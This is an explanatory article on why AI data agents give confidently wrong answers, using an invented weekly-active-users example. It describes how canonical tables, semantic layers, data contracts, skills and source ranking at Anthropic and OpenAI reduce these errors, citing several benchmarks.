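# Curated sources of truth and confident errors by AI agents

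## Confident errors and curated sources: the basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that takes several steps with tools, such as searching, querying a database or running code, to finish a task. Agents often give wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones. One remedy is to have the agent consult a curated source of truth before it answers. This is a set of data, definitions or documents that someone has chosen as authoritative, owns and keeps current. A routine business question such as "How many weekly active users do we have?" is enough to show the problem.

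Suppose a company's data warehouse (its central database for analysis) holds three tables that could be used to count weekly active users. The first has a row for every login. The second has a row for every event in the product, including visits by people who never logged in. A nightly job builds the third from the login table, leaving out accounts that the fraud team has flagged. The agent searches for "active users", picks the events table because the name fits, counts the distinct visitor codes from the past seven days and replies that the company has 1,312,000 weekly active users. The fraud-adjusted table would have given 840,000. (Both figures are invented.) The query ran and the arithmetic is correct, so nothing in the reply would give a reader reason to doubt it.

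Companies that build language models have this trouble with their own data. In *How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude*, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gives "active users" as an example of an ambiguous term, because it doesn't specify which actions count as active, whether fraudulent users are included, or how far back the count goes. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, describe a platform of 70,000 datasets at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where some tables include logged-out users and very similar ones do not. *AI Agents to Make Sense of Data at OpenAI*, a talk by Xu published in June 2026, includes an extreme case in which an agent without the right context put the number of ChatGPT users at 5 million when the actual figure was 800 million. Any OpenAI employee would notice an error that large, but an error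 of 50% is much easier to miss.

### What an agent draws on

An agent works in a loop. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' actions, describes a program around the model, called the harness, that supplies the task and the record of all tool calls so far. The model then either names the next call or ends the task. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, an agent differs from a single model call or a fixed script because it revises its behaviour as results come in. The loop helps with errors that show up in the results. If a faulty join returns zero rows, for example, OpenAI's agent looks for the cause and tries again. The loop does not help when a query on the wrong table returns a believable number, because nothing in the result reveals the error.

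The facts in an answer can come from parametric knowledge or retrieved context. Parametric knowledge, also called the model's memory, is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights. It stops at the end of training and normally contains nothing about a company's private tables. It can also mislead when it is accurate but about a different subject. In another of Xu's examples, an agent without company context took a question about Sora, OpenAI's new video generator, to be about a character in the Kingdom Hearts video games. Retrieved context is text or data that a search or query adds to the model's input while it works on a task.

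*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave its name to the method of connecting a trained text generator to a searchable index. The paper's system, which searched Wikipedia, wrote more specific and factual text than a strong generator working from its weights alone. The index stores each passage as a vector, a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system also turns the question into a vector, fetches the nearest passages and adds them to the model's input. OpenAI's data agent applies the method to descriptions of tables, which a daily job compiles from usage records, experts' notes and the code behind each table. But all three tables in the invented example would lie close to a question about active users, so similarity in meaning isn't enough to identify the right one.

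In text-to-SQL, a model turns a plain-language question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Writing valid SQL is no longer the main difficulty. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026), only 1.0% of GPT 6's queries and 2.6% of Claude 5's contained syntax errors, but 17.7% and 19.0%, respectively, lacked a dimension (a category such as region or age group) that the question called for.

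### What makes an error confident

A confident error is a wrong answer or action that comes with no warning that it may be wrong. "Confident" describes the reply, not the model's internal state. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, give an example based on cases they have met in practice. Someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. The agent counts the rows whose location column names the state and gets 2. The true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and the state now appears only in the prefix of the site identifier. The people who maintain the data know this, but it isn't recorded in the database.

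The probability of a confident error splits into two factors:

P(confident error) = P(wrong) × P(no warning given | wrong)

This is only the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any agent. Its use is to separate two things that a source of truth can change. If an agent gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and warns the user about 5 of them, it makes 15 confident errors. A source that supplies one agreed definition of "active user" lowers the number of wrong answers. A source can also leave that number alone and raise the number of warnings. Anthropic's agent ends each reply with a footer giving the kind of source it used, the age of the data and the team that owns them. Some sources go further and block the answer: Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, note that where software compiles the definitions into queries, a request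 for an undefined measure produces an error message instead of a number. (Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells such software.)

The two factors can move in opposite directions. If a new source fixes exactly the 5 errors that the agent used to flag, wrong answers fall from 20 to 15 and accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but users still receive 15 confident errors.

Accuracy and silence also come apart across models. Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses and lets a model decline without penalty. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. That is close to the second factor, if one counts every failure to give the right answer as "wrong" and a refusal as a warning. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current edition, Claude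 Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, the remaining figures follow:

| | Not correct | Wrong answer, given not correct | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% | about 69% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 41% | 11% | about 5% |

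By this count, the model that recalls more facts makes four to five times as many confident errors. The test gives models nothing to look up, so it measures memory and restraint and doesn't predict how either model would do with a good source to consult.

Models that write database queries also often make choices without telling the user. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, wrote 204 requests that each left one calculation choice open, such as whether to count rows or distinct entities. They asked four current models to state any assumption that mattered and to include SQL for other readings. The models mentioned the open choice in only 38% to 70% of cases. Lack of ability explains little of this, since the same models got 80% to 98% of the requests right when the wording settled the choice. Either reading of an open request is legitimate, so an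 unstated choice is an error only if the user meant the other reading, but in that case the user has no way to tell.

Asking an agent how sure it is does not reliably warn of errors. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three coding agents solved between 22% and 35% of their tasks, and all overestimated their chances of success. In one example, the estimate was 72% before any code was written and rose to 78% midway through the task.

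Warnings can also make an agent less useful. An agent that attached a caveat to every reply would make no confident errors by this definition, but it would be close to useless. Venkat and Anjali audited a production system that withholds answers when its confidence score is low. On BIRD, a standard text-to-SQL test, the system withheld 35.7% of its correct answers.

### What makes a source curated

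Four properties make a source curated. Somebody chose it over the alternatives. It has an owner, a person or team who decides on changes and answers for mistakes. The owner maintains it, updating its definitions when the product changes. Finally, it is authoritative for a stated scope. For example, the official count of weekly active users may be authoritative for reports to management but not for invoices.

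A raw data store lacks most of this even when every row in it is accurate. The invented warehouse contained the right table, but nothing marked it as the right one. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev, the schema lists the tables and columns that exist, while a curated document describes what they mean and how to use them. A pile of documents does include such explanations, but it mixes old drafts with current policy and has no rule about which prevails. An outdated internal wiki contributed to an incident at Amazon. The open web has no single owner and lacks most of a company's internal definitions. A particular website can still qualify as a curated source, such as a national statistics office's page on unemployment, which has an owner, a scope and a revision schedule.

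Whether a curated source can be wrong depends on the question. A company decides for itself whether opening its app for two seconds makes someone "active", and the source is right because it records that decision. But the number of sites that hold a chemical is a fact about the world, and an official register can be wrong about it. Curation can't guarantee that the register is accurate, but it provides one place to correct mistakes and a person whose job is to correct them.

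The phrase "single source of truth" comes from data management and is older than language models. It means arranging an organisation's data so that people edit each item in only one place, and every other system reads from there or holds a read-only copy. This is meant to prevent discrepancies, such as a customer's address differing between the billing and shipping systems. Related terms are the "system of record", the authoritative system for a given item, and the "golden record", the valid version of an entry. Semantic layers and data contracts extend the idea from stored values to their definitions and permitted uses.

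Anthropic's data team points out that the user of a data model used to be a data expert, but is now an agent acting for people who may know little about the underlying tables. A sales manager who gets the wrong user count in a chat window is much less likely to notice the error than an analyst who pulled the number directly.

### Where an answer can fail

Between the making of a source and the user's reading of a reply, an answer can fail at five points.

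1. The entry is missing or out of date. Nobody has defined "weekly active users", or the definition is older than a product whose users it should include.
2. The agent does not find the entry. Emma Tang of OpenAI told VentureBeat that finding the right table is "the biggest problem with this agent", and the haystack is growing: ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* gives a figure of 90,000 datasets for May 2026.
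3. The agent finds the entry but does not believe it, in the sense that the reply follows the model's memory instead. The governed table shows this week's count, and the agent reports a figure from an old press article.
4. The agent believes the entry and misapplies it. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a certain bank. Counting the rows of the joined tables, where one account can appear many times, gives 2,260. Counting each account once gives 55.
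5. Nothing flags the failure. Anthropic describes the answer that is wrong, looks plausible and meets no objection as the one failure its safeguards do not fully catch, and says it has no robust solution yet.

A failure at any of the first four points can make the answer wrong, and a failure at the fifth makes the error confident. An agent that passed each of the first four points 95% of the time, independently, would pass all four on only about 81% of questions, though it might guess some of the remaining questions correctly.

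Anthropic attributes the overwhelming majority of its agent's inaccurate answers to ambiguous concepts, stale data and failed retrieval, all of which belong to the first two points. This is probably because a model learns little about a company's private metrics in training, so it has little reason to disbelieve the warehouse. Disbelief should be more common in law and medicine, which models have read a great deal about in training.

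Some evidence suggests that better models reduce these failures, but models also need data that contain the relevant definitions. Anthropic warns that companies often build infrastructure around weaknesses that the next model removes. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and frontier models on command-line tasks, the best-calibrated model overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the worst by 38. In tests by Xu, Lin and Ma, the larger model of each family gave both readings of an open request about two to three times as often as the smaller one. But no model, however capable, can deduce from its weights a definition of "active" that a company chose last month. Venkat and Anjali make the same point about automatic checkers, which cannot recover a definition that is missing from the evidence they are given.

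In the official-statistics benchmark, the rate of missing dimensions stays between 17.7% and 22.8% across the four models tested, but the rate of superfluous dimensions ranges from 14.2% for GPT 6 to 36.2% for Llama 4. The paper concludes that the bottleneck depends on the question and its tables rather than on a particular model. This fits the results for missing dimensions but understates how much the choice of model affects superfluous ones.

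A stronger model can also improve the data. OpenAI has its coding agent, Codex, read the code behind important tables every day and write down what each table contains and leaves out. Human curators would otherwise have to do this work, and with 70,000 datasets they would leave most of it undone. If such a system becomes more accurate, the gain could come from the model that answers or from the descriptions that another model wrote for it. Finding out which requires an experiment that holds one of them fixed.

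## How a source of truth is built and governed

A human analyst who found three tables for active users in the hypothetical warehouse would probably ask a colleague which one to use. An agent usually picks one and carries on, so the company has to decide beforehand which table is the right one.

### From three tables to one definition

First, someone with authority over the number makes the fraud-adjusted table the canonical dataset for active users, meaning the one the company declares correct. Anthropic gives this step the most weight because ambiguous concepts are by far the most common cause of its agent's errors. OpenAI makes a similar choice among old queries. Emma Tang told VentureBeat that most of the query history is people glancing at a table's first ten rows. Her team therefore flags canonical dashboards and executive reports as "source of truth" and gives everything else a lower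 priority.

Next, Anthropic retires the near-duplicates. Declaring one table canonical does little good if the events table still comes up in every search under a better-fitting name. Some copies stay because they make queries cheaper or faster, but Anthropic derives these mechanically from the canonical data, so they can't end up with different definitions.

Tests of skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent opens when they look relevant, provide some experimental support for clearing away alternatives. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) compares agents told to load all the right skills, agents left to choose for themselves, and agents choosing when distracting skills from a collection of 34,000 are also available. All three groups had the right skills available, but performance dropped substantially from each condition to the next.

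The canonical table then needs an owner, who writes the definition, approves changes and settles disputes. For weekly active users, the definition counts distinct accounts that logged in, excludes those the fraud team has flagged and specifies which seven days to use. In Anthropic's template for warehouse instructions, "last week" means the last complete calendar week, not the past seven days. The template also sets a default time zone and warns that some tables receive data late, so the agent should count back from the latest date in the table. According to the template, the main way answers go wrong is that the agent improvises a filter instead of using the official definition of a population.

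Longer definitions aren't necessarily better. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how expert-written skills change agents' success on 87 tasks. Compact skills raised the pass rate by 19.0 percentage points and standard-length skills by 21.5, but the longest skills raised it by only 0.7. The last figure is uncertain because only five tasks had skills that long. Anthropic had a similar experience, though, when three further consecutive rounds of refinement made its documents longer and its answers worse.

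The owner also records each table's lineage, meaning the data it is built from. The lineage of the fraud-adjusted table would show that a nightly job builds it from the login table and the fraud team's list, so a fault in either puts the count in doubt. When no definition covers a question, Anthropic's agent uses lineage, along with how often other code refers to each table, to find a governed table from which it can calculate an answer.

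Finally, the company has to make people and agents use the source of truth. At Anthropic, tooling sends the agent to the canonical definitions first, automated checks reject code changes that bypass them, and other teams must build on the governed data or explain why not. Anthropic warns that without enforcement, the rival candidates soon come back. *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) describes a stricter measure for the version of the agent that answers questions in the company's chat program. The account it uses to query the warehouse cannot read raw event streams, and if a question needs such data, the agent replies that it has no access. With that restriction, the agent in the invented example could not have reported 1,312,000 users from the events table.

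### The governance practices behind these steps

Most of these steps belong to data governance, an organisation's rules on who owns, defines and may change data, and how to check its quality. Master data management applies these rules to records that many systems share, such as those for customers and products. It includes matching duplicate records, choosing which system's value to keep when values conflict, and assigning a steward to each kind of record.

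A data catalogue is a searchable inventory of datasets with their descriptions, owners and often their lineage. Anthropic's catalogue tracks lineage for each column, which helps protect personal data. According to Peng and Zhao, Claude scans new columns and flags those that may hold personal data, and a human decides on the label. Lineage then carries the label to every derived table, and the warehouse hides the labelled columns from the agent.

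A data contract puts much of this in a file that software can read. The *Open Data Contract Standard (ODCS)*, from the Linux Foundation project Bitol, defines a contract as the agreement between a data producer and its consumers, with sections for the schema, data quality, team, access roles and service levels, among others. A July 2023 release let a table's entry include an "authoritative definitions" field, which links to the agreed meaning. A steering committee of 16 people from 14 companies backed version 3. Version 3.1.0 lets one contract refer to parts of another, so a company can define a customer identifier once and reuse it.

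*Authoring Contracts*, a guide to software that implements the standard, lists five required fields, which are the first five in this invented contract for the fraud-adjusted table:

```yaml
apiVersion: v3.1.0
kind: DataContract
id: weekly-active-users
version: "1.0.0"
status: active
schema:
  - name: logins_fraud_adjusted
    description: >
      One row per login, without accounts flagged by the fraud team.
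      Weekly active users = distinct account_id over the last
      complete calendar week.
    properties:
      - name: account_id
        logicalType: string
        required: true
slaProperties:
  - property: frequency
    value: 1
    unit: d
team:
  name: growth-data
```

A program can check that every row has an account identifier and that the table updates daily, but it can't use this file to check whether a query follows the description, because the description is written in prose.

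### What each form of source guarantees

A company can give an agent its definition in three main forms, and they differ in how much they leave to the model.

In a compiled semantic layer, software writes the query. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, describe the version sold by their employer, dbt Labs. A company using it defines its metrics, the dimensions users can break them down by, and the relationships between tables. The model only translates the question into a metric and some dimensions, for example "weekly active users" and "last week". An engine called MetricFlow turns that request into SQL, and the same request always produces the same SQL. If the model picks the right metric and dimensions, the joins and the aggregation will follow the company's definitions.

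The layer limits which questions the agent can answer. In Ganz and Perigaud's test, it initially returned an error for 3 of the 11 questions because they required too many steps between tables. The layer can also silently return wrong data, although Ganz and Perigaud conclude that it never does. If the company has defined both "weekly active accounts" and "weekly active visitors", the agent can ask for the wrong one and get a believable answer. The compiled query will also run without an error on a table that the nightly job failed to update.

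When a source of truth is a prose document, the model has to write the query itself. Anthropic's reference documents describe what one row of each table represents, what the table leaves out, when to use it and which mistakes a senior analyst would warn about. Prose can include advice that is hard to turn into code, such as a note that the data still contains old product names, so the agent should filter by the old name but write the new one. However, nothing forces the agent to follow the advice. It can read the entry for weekly active users and still count logins instead of accounts.

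The third form is a data contract that contains both definitions and rules. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) tested such a contract on DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks. The file held the definitions for its subject and a list of permitted tables and operations, which the agent's tools enforced. Agents without these controls submitted 166 statements that would have changed data, while agents with them submitted none.

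The rules don't make the model apply the definitions correctly, though. When Ye compiled the contract's SQL expressions into ready-made tables, the tables gave the right answer on all 176 tasks they covered. Models working from the contract scored 5 to 39 points lower, and the gap shrank as the models became more capable. So a compiled layer's advantage in accuracy may largely disappear with better models, but the layer would still give the same answer every time and return an error where it has no definition.

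The differences are easiest to see in what happens to three requests from the invented company:

| | Compiled semantic layer | Prose document | Contract with enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's active users | The software's query returns 840,000 | The agent gets 840,000 if it applies the whole definition | The agent gets 840,000 if it applies the whole definition |
| The agent reaches for the events table | The layer offers no such metric | The query runs and returns 1,312,000 | The tool refuses the query |
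| Active users by country, which nobody has defined | Error message | The agent improvises | The agent improvises from permitted tables |

If a company lets its agent write raw SQL whenever the semantic layer returns an error, it loses part of the first column's protection. Anthropic allows this fallback but tries to keep it rare. Its template lists the reasons agents give for skipping the layer, such as "needs a join", with a rebuttal to each.

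### Two systems in use

Anthropic's system has four layers and uses several of these forms at once. The data foundations are the warehouse's tables, the code that builds them, and their tests and descriptions. Above them are the sources of truth that the agent consults to navigate the data. Anthropic ranks these by trust: the semantic layer, then lineage, then past queries, then business context. Business context is an index of documents, roadmaps and decision logs, from which the agent can learn which product "the Q2 launch" refers to.

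Skills, the third layer, are instructions for using the first two. One skill, the router, requires the agent to try the semantic layer first and directs it to one of about 30 reference files for anything that layer doesn't cover. A companion skill sets out the steps a senior analyst would follow: clarify the question, find the sources, run the query, and pass the result to other agents instructed to challenge its assumptions. Anthropic credits skills with most of its agent's accuracy, which was no higher than 21% without them and is above 95% with them. Validation, the fourth layer, includes tests before launch and monitoring afterwards. At first, a business area could announce the agent to its staff only after the agent had passed about 90% of that area's test questions.

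OpenAI's agent, as Xu and colleagues describe it, draws on six layers of context to work with the company's 70,000 datasets:

1. Table usage: column names and types, lineage, and past queries, which show which tables people usually join.
2. Human annotations: experts' notes on what tables and columns mean and on their known problems.
3. Codex enrichment: what Codex learns from the code that builds a table, such as whether it covers only ChatGPT's own traffic.
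4. Institutional knowledge: chat messages and documents on launches, incidents, code names and the official definitions of key metrics.
5. Memory: corrections that the agent or its users saved in earlier conversations.
6. Runtime context: live queries to the warehouse when the other layers have nothing on a table or are out of date.

Some answers depend on a single layer. When a user asked why use of ChatGPT's connectors dipped in December, the agent traced the dip to a logging fault that had begun on 13 November 2025. In the usage table alone, the dip would have looked like a loss of interest. The agent needed memory to answer a question about one experiment, because the right filter depended on an exact string that it could not have guessed.

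Both companies index internal documents, rely on experts to explain what tables mean, and test their agents on curated pairs of questions and answers. Tang told VentureBeat that giving the agent a smaller, more accurate and better curated set of material improved results, which fits Anthropic's experience with its growing documents.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents begin an answer differently. Anthropic's must try the compiled layer first. OpenAI's searches descriptions of tables and compares candidates. Tang says it tends to settle on a table too early, so OpenAI prompts it to check more sources before starting the analysis. OpenAI's users can save a correction to a memory shared across the company, whereas at Anthropic a correction becomes a proposed edit for the owner of that business area to approve. OpenAI's method is faster, but a mistaken correction could presumably reach everyone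 before an expert sees it.

Their advice on prescriptive instructions differs, but the two positions are compatible if a company is strict about where a number comes from and leaves the model free in how to analyse it. Xu and colleagues found that highly prescriptive prompts made results worse, because questions that look alike differ in their details and rigid instructions pushed the agent down wrong paths. Anthropic's template often uses words like "mandatory" and "required", but most of Anthropic's strict rules concern which source to use and what to check, and the company deliberately keeps "prescriptive recipes that go stale" out of its reference documents. OpenAI's instruction to verify the table first is also a rule about sources.

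Li and colleagues give some independent support for this. Expert-written skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of their 87 tasks. Among such cases, they found skills that prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure, replaced a better approach the agent would have taken on its own, or sent it to a tool it couldn't debug.

### Whether models can write the entries

A model can write the entries, as Codex does at OpenAI. This saves human curators a lot of work, but the evidence on how well it works is mixed.

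Anthropic had a model generate metric definitions from raw tables and query logs. The definitions looked plausible but contained the ambiguities the team wanted to remove, and the agent did worse with them than with a smaller set curated by people. Li and colleagues had agents write their own skills before attempting each task. In the three set-ups they tested, these agents' pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than those of agents with no skills, while expert-written skills raised pass rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

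Poor content explains only part of that deficit. In two of the set-ups, Li and colleagues audited 12 runs and found that in 10 the agent never opened the skills written for it. In the third, writing the skill sometimes used up the effort that the task needed. But some skills contained confident errors. One stated as a "critical gotcha" that a 3D scan used millimetres, and agents ran its conversion script without question and submitted a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's checker later accepted the millimetre reading too, so the example is better evidence that agents used the skill without question than that the skill was wrong. *SkillGenBench* (2026) notes that these skills were written after the agent had seen the task and were used immediately, so the result doesn't cover a library prepared in advance.

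Results for coding agents are weaker but point in the same direction. Many software projects include a file called AGENTS.md that describes the project to these agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Files written by developers raised success by 2.4% on average, and files written by models lowered it by 2%. Neither differed significantly from having no file, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models' (p = 0.038).

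By contrast, Ganz and Perigaud asked a model to close the gap in their semantic layer's coverage. It wrote definitions for three new tables, and the layer could then answer all 11 questions. Gwimm and Eisenach (2026), in *Beyond the Harness*, report a larger success at Amazon. Their system selects past queries for each table and has a model condense them into a reference card with common joins, filters and sample SQL. A search procedure repeatedly changes how the system selects and summarises past queries, and keeps only the changes that lead to better queries. When these cards replaced handwritten documentation, the structural similarity between Claude Sonnet 4.6's queries and the correct ones rose from 0.490 to 0.550, where 1 means identical. A smaller model, Qwen Coder, improved from 0.407 to 0.509. On a public test without Amazon's usage records, the cards performed about the same as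 raw past queries (6.67% against 6.33% correct).

Testing the entries before use probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, ran both methods on 83 tasks from SkillsBench with the same model, GPT-6 Luna. The model passed 45.5% of attempts without skills, 42.9% with skills it had simply written for itself and 56.4% with human-written ones. It passed 60.7% when an agent had studied failed attempts, revised the skill, tested the revision and submitted it to an independent reviewer. Machine-written skills therefore beat human-written ones overall after testing and revision. Human-written skills still led in cybersecurity, natural science and finance, and in finance the revised skills scored 26.7%, slightly below the 28.9% without skills.

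This method needs a way to score answers automatically, which a new metric doesn't have. A company can write test questions with agreed answers, but to record that there were 840,000 active users last week, someone must first decide what "active" means. People would then still be defining the metric, but through tests instead of prose.

The difference between facts and company decisions matters here too. Codex can read the nightly job and correctly report that the table leaves out flagged accounts, because the code determines what the table contains. But the company has to decide whether to call that count its "active users", and the query logs contain every team's conflicting answer. Query logs can also make a habit look like a rule. Gwimm and Eisenach's sample card, for a table of university rooms, notes that all 12 past queries were restricted to academic buildings. That restriction may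 be part of the official definition or just what twelve people happened to want, and the log doesn't show which. Ganz and Perigaud's model had an easier task, since the 11 questions were known in advance and it mainly had to join tables.

The coding results are probably weak evidence about warehouses. In a warehouse, the whole problem is often a missing fact, but missing knowledge wasn't what held the coding agents back. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable effect of context files on two agents' success, although with at most 17 tasks per agent the study could have missed a moderate one. The near misses Khatri examined were engineering failures. One agent, for example, retried after a login token had expired when the task called for refreshing it beforehand, a mistake that a description of the project would not have fixed.

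If human time is scarce, people should probably spend it on the entries that determine which source the agent uses. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares data agents with and without a semantic layer and separates the effects of the layer's parts. The part that helps the agent find the right source corrected 47 wrong answers per 1,000 runs and made 17 right answers wrong. The part that describes the values in the data corrected 6 and made 2 wrong. A model attributed these changes to the parts, and a second model agreed with it only moderately. Anthropic divides the work in a similar way. Claude drafts column descriptions and proposes documentation for metrics, but a person owns each definition.

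## How an agent finds the right entry and ranks sources that disagree

An agent can report the wrong number of weekly active users even when the company keeps a good definition of the metric. Sometimes the agent never opens the definition, and better search can help with that. In other cases, it opens both the definition and an old slide that defines the metric differently, so it also needs a way to rank the two sources.

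### Three ways to search

Similarity search handles paraphrase well, so it will probably match a question about "weekly actives" to the entry on weekly active users. But the rule an agent needs often concerns a step that the question doesn't mention. *Arming Data Agents with Tribal Knowledge* (Agarwal, Biswal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sales table whose brand column is only partly filled in, while the product name reliably starts with the brand, as in "Nike Air Max". For a question about one brand's sales, which didn't mention columns, similarity search returned a similar past question that involved neither column. The agent used the incomplete brand column and also copied an irrelevant filter from the old query.

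Keyword search matches exact strings, so it is good at finding column names, error codes and internal code names, which similarity search can mix up. But it misses synonyms, and like similarity search, it doesn't show which match is correct.

A routing document is a short index of which file covers which kind of question, and the agent reads it before searching anything else. Anthropic's system has one, and the reference files it points to also contain explicit instructions on when to use them. One file, for example, is for questions about the effect of an experiment and not for raw event counts. Because the agent reads the index instead of comparing vectors, it can reason about what the question will require. But someone has to write the index, and a mistake about a subject will probably send the agent to the wrong file for every question on it.

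*A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds tables in a similar way, with no similarity search when it answers. The agent reads a catalogue that gives each table a one-line description and its key columns, picks the tables it needs and fetches their full descriptions. If a query fails because a table or column is missing, the agent returns to the catalogue for more. It answered 91.7% of 900 questions correctly. Accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points when the agent could no longer fetch more tables after an error, and by 15.0 points when it saw only column names and types, without the descriptions, permitted values and samples. The questions covered only 15 types of record, so picking the right table was far easier than among OpenAI's 70,000 datasets, but the agent still needed the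 descriptions to use the tables it had found.

### Anthropic's search experiment

Anthropic tested whether a company's past queries could substitute for this curation, since they already contain the answers to many common questions. It used an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one part of a system and keeps the rest fixed. The team gave its agent keyword search over thousands of files containing the SQL behind the company's dashboards, data transformations and analysts' notebooks. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, even though transcripts confirmed that the agent read these files before every answer.

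The team then checked whether the files lacked the answers. The files contained the answers to about 80% of the questions the agent had got wrong. If access to the files helped at all, those questions should have changed from wrong to right more often than the rest, but they didn't.

Anthropic doesn't give the agent's accuracy before the change, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. If the agent was already 95% accurate, perfect use of the files could have added only about 4 percentage points (80% of the remaining 5). The comparison between questions with and without an answer in the files is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, although it would rest on few questions if the agent made few errors.

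Anthropic concluded that the agent lacked structure, meaning a way to get from a question to the right table and measure. A past query shows what somebody calculated, but often not what they wanted to know or whether the result was right. In the invented warehouse, the files would include a growth team's count from the events table, a security team's count from the login table and an executive dashboard built on the fraud-adjusted table. To choose between them, the agent has to know which definition is official, which is what it was searching for. Past queries became useful at Anthropic after the team distilled them into reference documents for each business area.

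### Holding a rule, locating it and applying it

Two benchmarks separate these steps. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EntSQL*, collected 1,066 questions from one company's real logs, covering finance, treasury, human resources and two other areas. Answering 96% of them takes business knowledge that is in neither the question nor the database schema. The test has three versions. In one, the system gets only the question and the schema. In another it also gets a document on the business area, and in the third it gets a short extract instead, in which experts have picked out the relevant rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the best average in all three. Human experts answered a sample of 212 questions under the same conditions:

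| | Question and schema | With the document | With the expert-picked rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all questions | 6.8% | 15.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Code, sample | 6.1% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Human experts, sample | 33.5% | 46.2% | 84.0% |

The documents average about 3,000 to 4,000 words, which fits easily into a model's input, so an agent given the document usually had the rule it needed. Having experts locate that rule for the agent added another 5.5 points. Locating it helped the human experts much more, by 37.8 points. The agent's larger problem was applying the rule. Liao and colleagues classified 982 failures by one model, Qwen 3.6 Max, and found a wrong filter in 54.6% of them, such as a missing condition or a condition on the wrong column. Another 14.4% had the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or business unit.

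The averages are low partly because every system scored close to zero on the 351 finance questions, even with the expert-picked rules. Without those questions, Claude Code's 21.4% would be roughly 32%. The models also date from early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

Agarwal and colleagues looked more closely at how to deliver a rule. They had an agent running on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, attempt 34 practice questions. From its mistakes, their system wrote 80 general rules, such as the one about finding brands in the product name. Each rule came with conditions for its use: the tables, columns, data types and SQL keywords that a query would contain if the rule applied to it. For a new question, the agent first wrote a draft query in named parts. The system then compared each part with these conditions and used the matching rules to correct it. They tested this and several alternatives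 on 101 further questions:

| Rules the agent received | When it received them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.7% |
| Those most similar to the question | Before writing the query | 31.7% |
| All 80 | While revising the draft | 35.6% |
| Those most similar to the question | While revising each part | 35.7% |
| Those matching the draft as a whole | While revising each part | 41.6% |
| Those matching each part | While revising each part | 44.6% |

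Two changes raised accuracy from 31.7% to 44.6%. Giving the agent the same kind of search results later, when it had a draft to correct, added 4.0 points. Searching by the parts of the draft instead of by the question added the other 8.9. Similarity search on the question did no better than giving the agent all 80 rules at once, and the agent scored 9 points lower with all 80 than with about four well-chosen ones at a time. With 101 questions, each point is about one question, so the 3-point gap between the last two rows could be chance, but the 13-point gap between 31.7% and 44.6% probably isn't.

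A draft query helps because it contains the steps that the question leaves out. "How many weekly active users do we have?" doesn't mention fraud, but a draft that counts rows in the login table can lead the system to fetch the rule about flagged accounts. Neither benchmark suggests that a longer document is enough. A rule is most useful when the agent gets it at the step where it applies, but even that would not fix most of the agent's errors in *EntSQL*.

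### When the retrieved sources disagree

An inter-source conflict is a disagreement between two or more retrieved sources, as distinct from one between a source and the model's own memory. What an agent should do about it depends on the cause. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts the conflicts found in search results into four kinds:

- Complementary information: the question is underspecified, and the sources answer different versions of it.
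- Conflicting opinions or research: people who have studied the matter disagree.
- Outdated information: the facts changed after one source appeared.
- Misinformation: one source is wrong or misleading.

When sources conflict because some are outdated or contain misinformation, the agent should find and give the correct answer. Giving only one answer would mislead the user if the sources complement each other or reflect a real disagreement.

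Several signals can help an agent settle a conflict between sources. Declared authority is the best one inside a company, because someone with the power to decide has already decided, but it applies only within its stated scope. Dates help separate an old definition from its replacement, although the newest document may be a draft that nobody approved. Origin also matters, because a table built directly from login records is closer to the facts than a slide that quotes it. Agreement among sources counts only if they are independent, so ten slides that copy their number from one dashboard are a single piece of evidence.

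Anthropic's descending order of trust, from the semantic layer down to business context, settles many conflicts in advance. If the semantic layer gives 840,000 active users and an analyst's old notebook gives 1,312,000, the agent should report 840,000 without judging which query looks more convincing. Sources rank higher the more directly they tie a question to a governed number. Lower sources are still useful, since only business context can reveal that two teams use one term differently.

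### Two correct revenue figures

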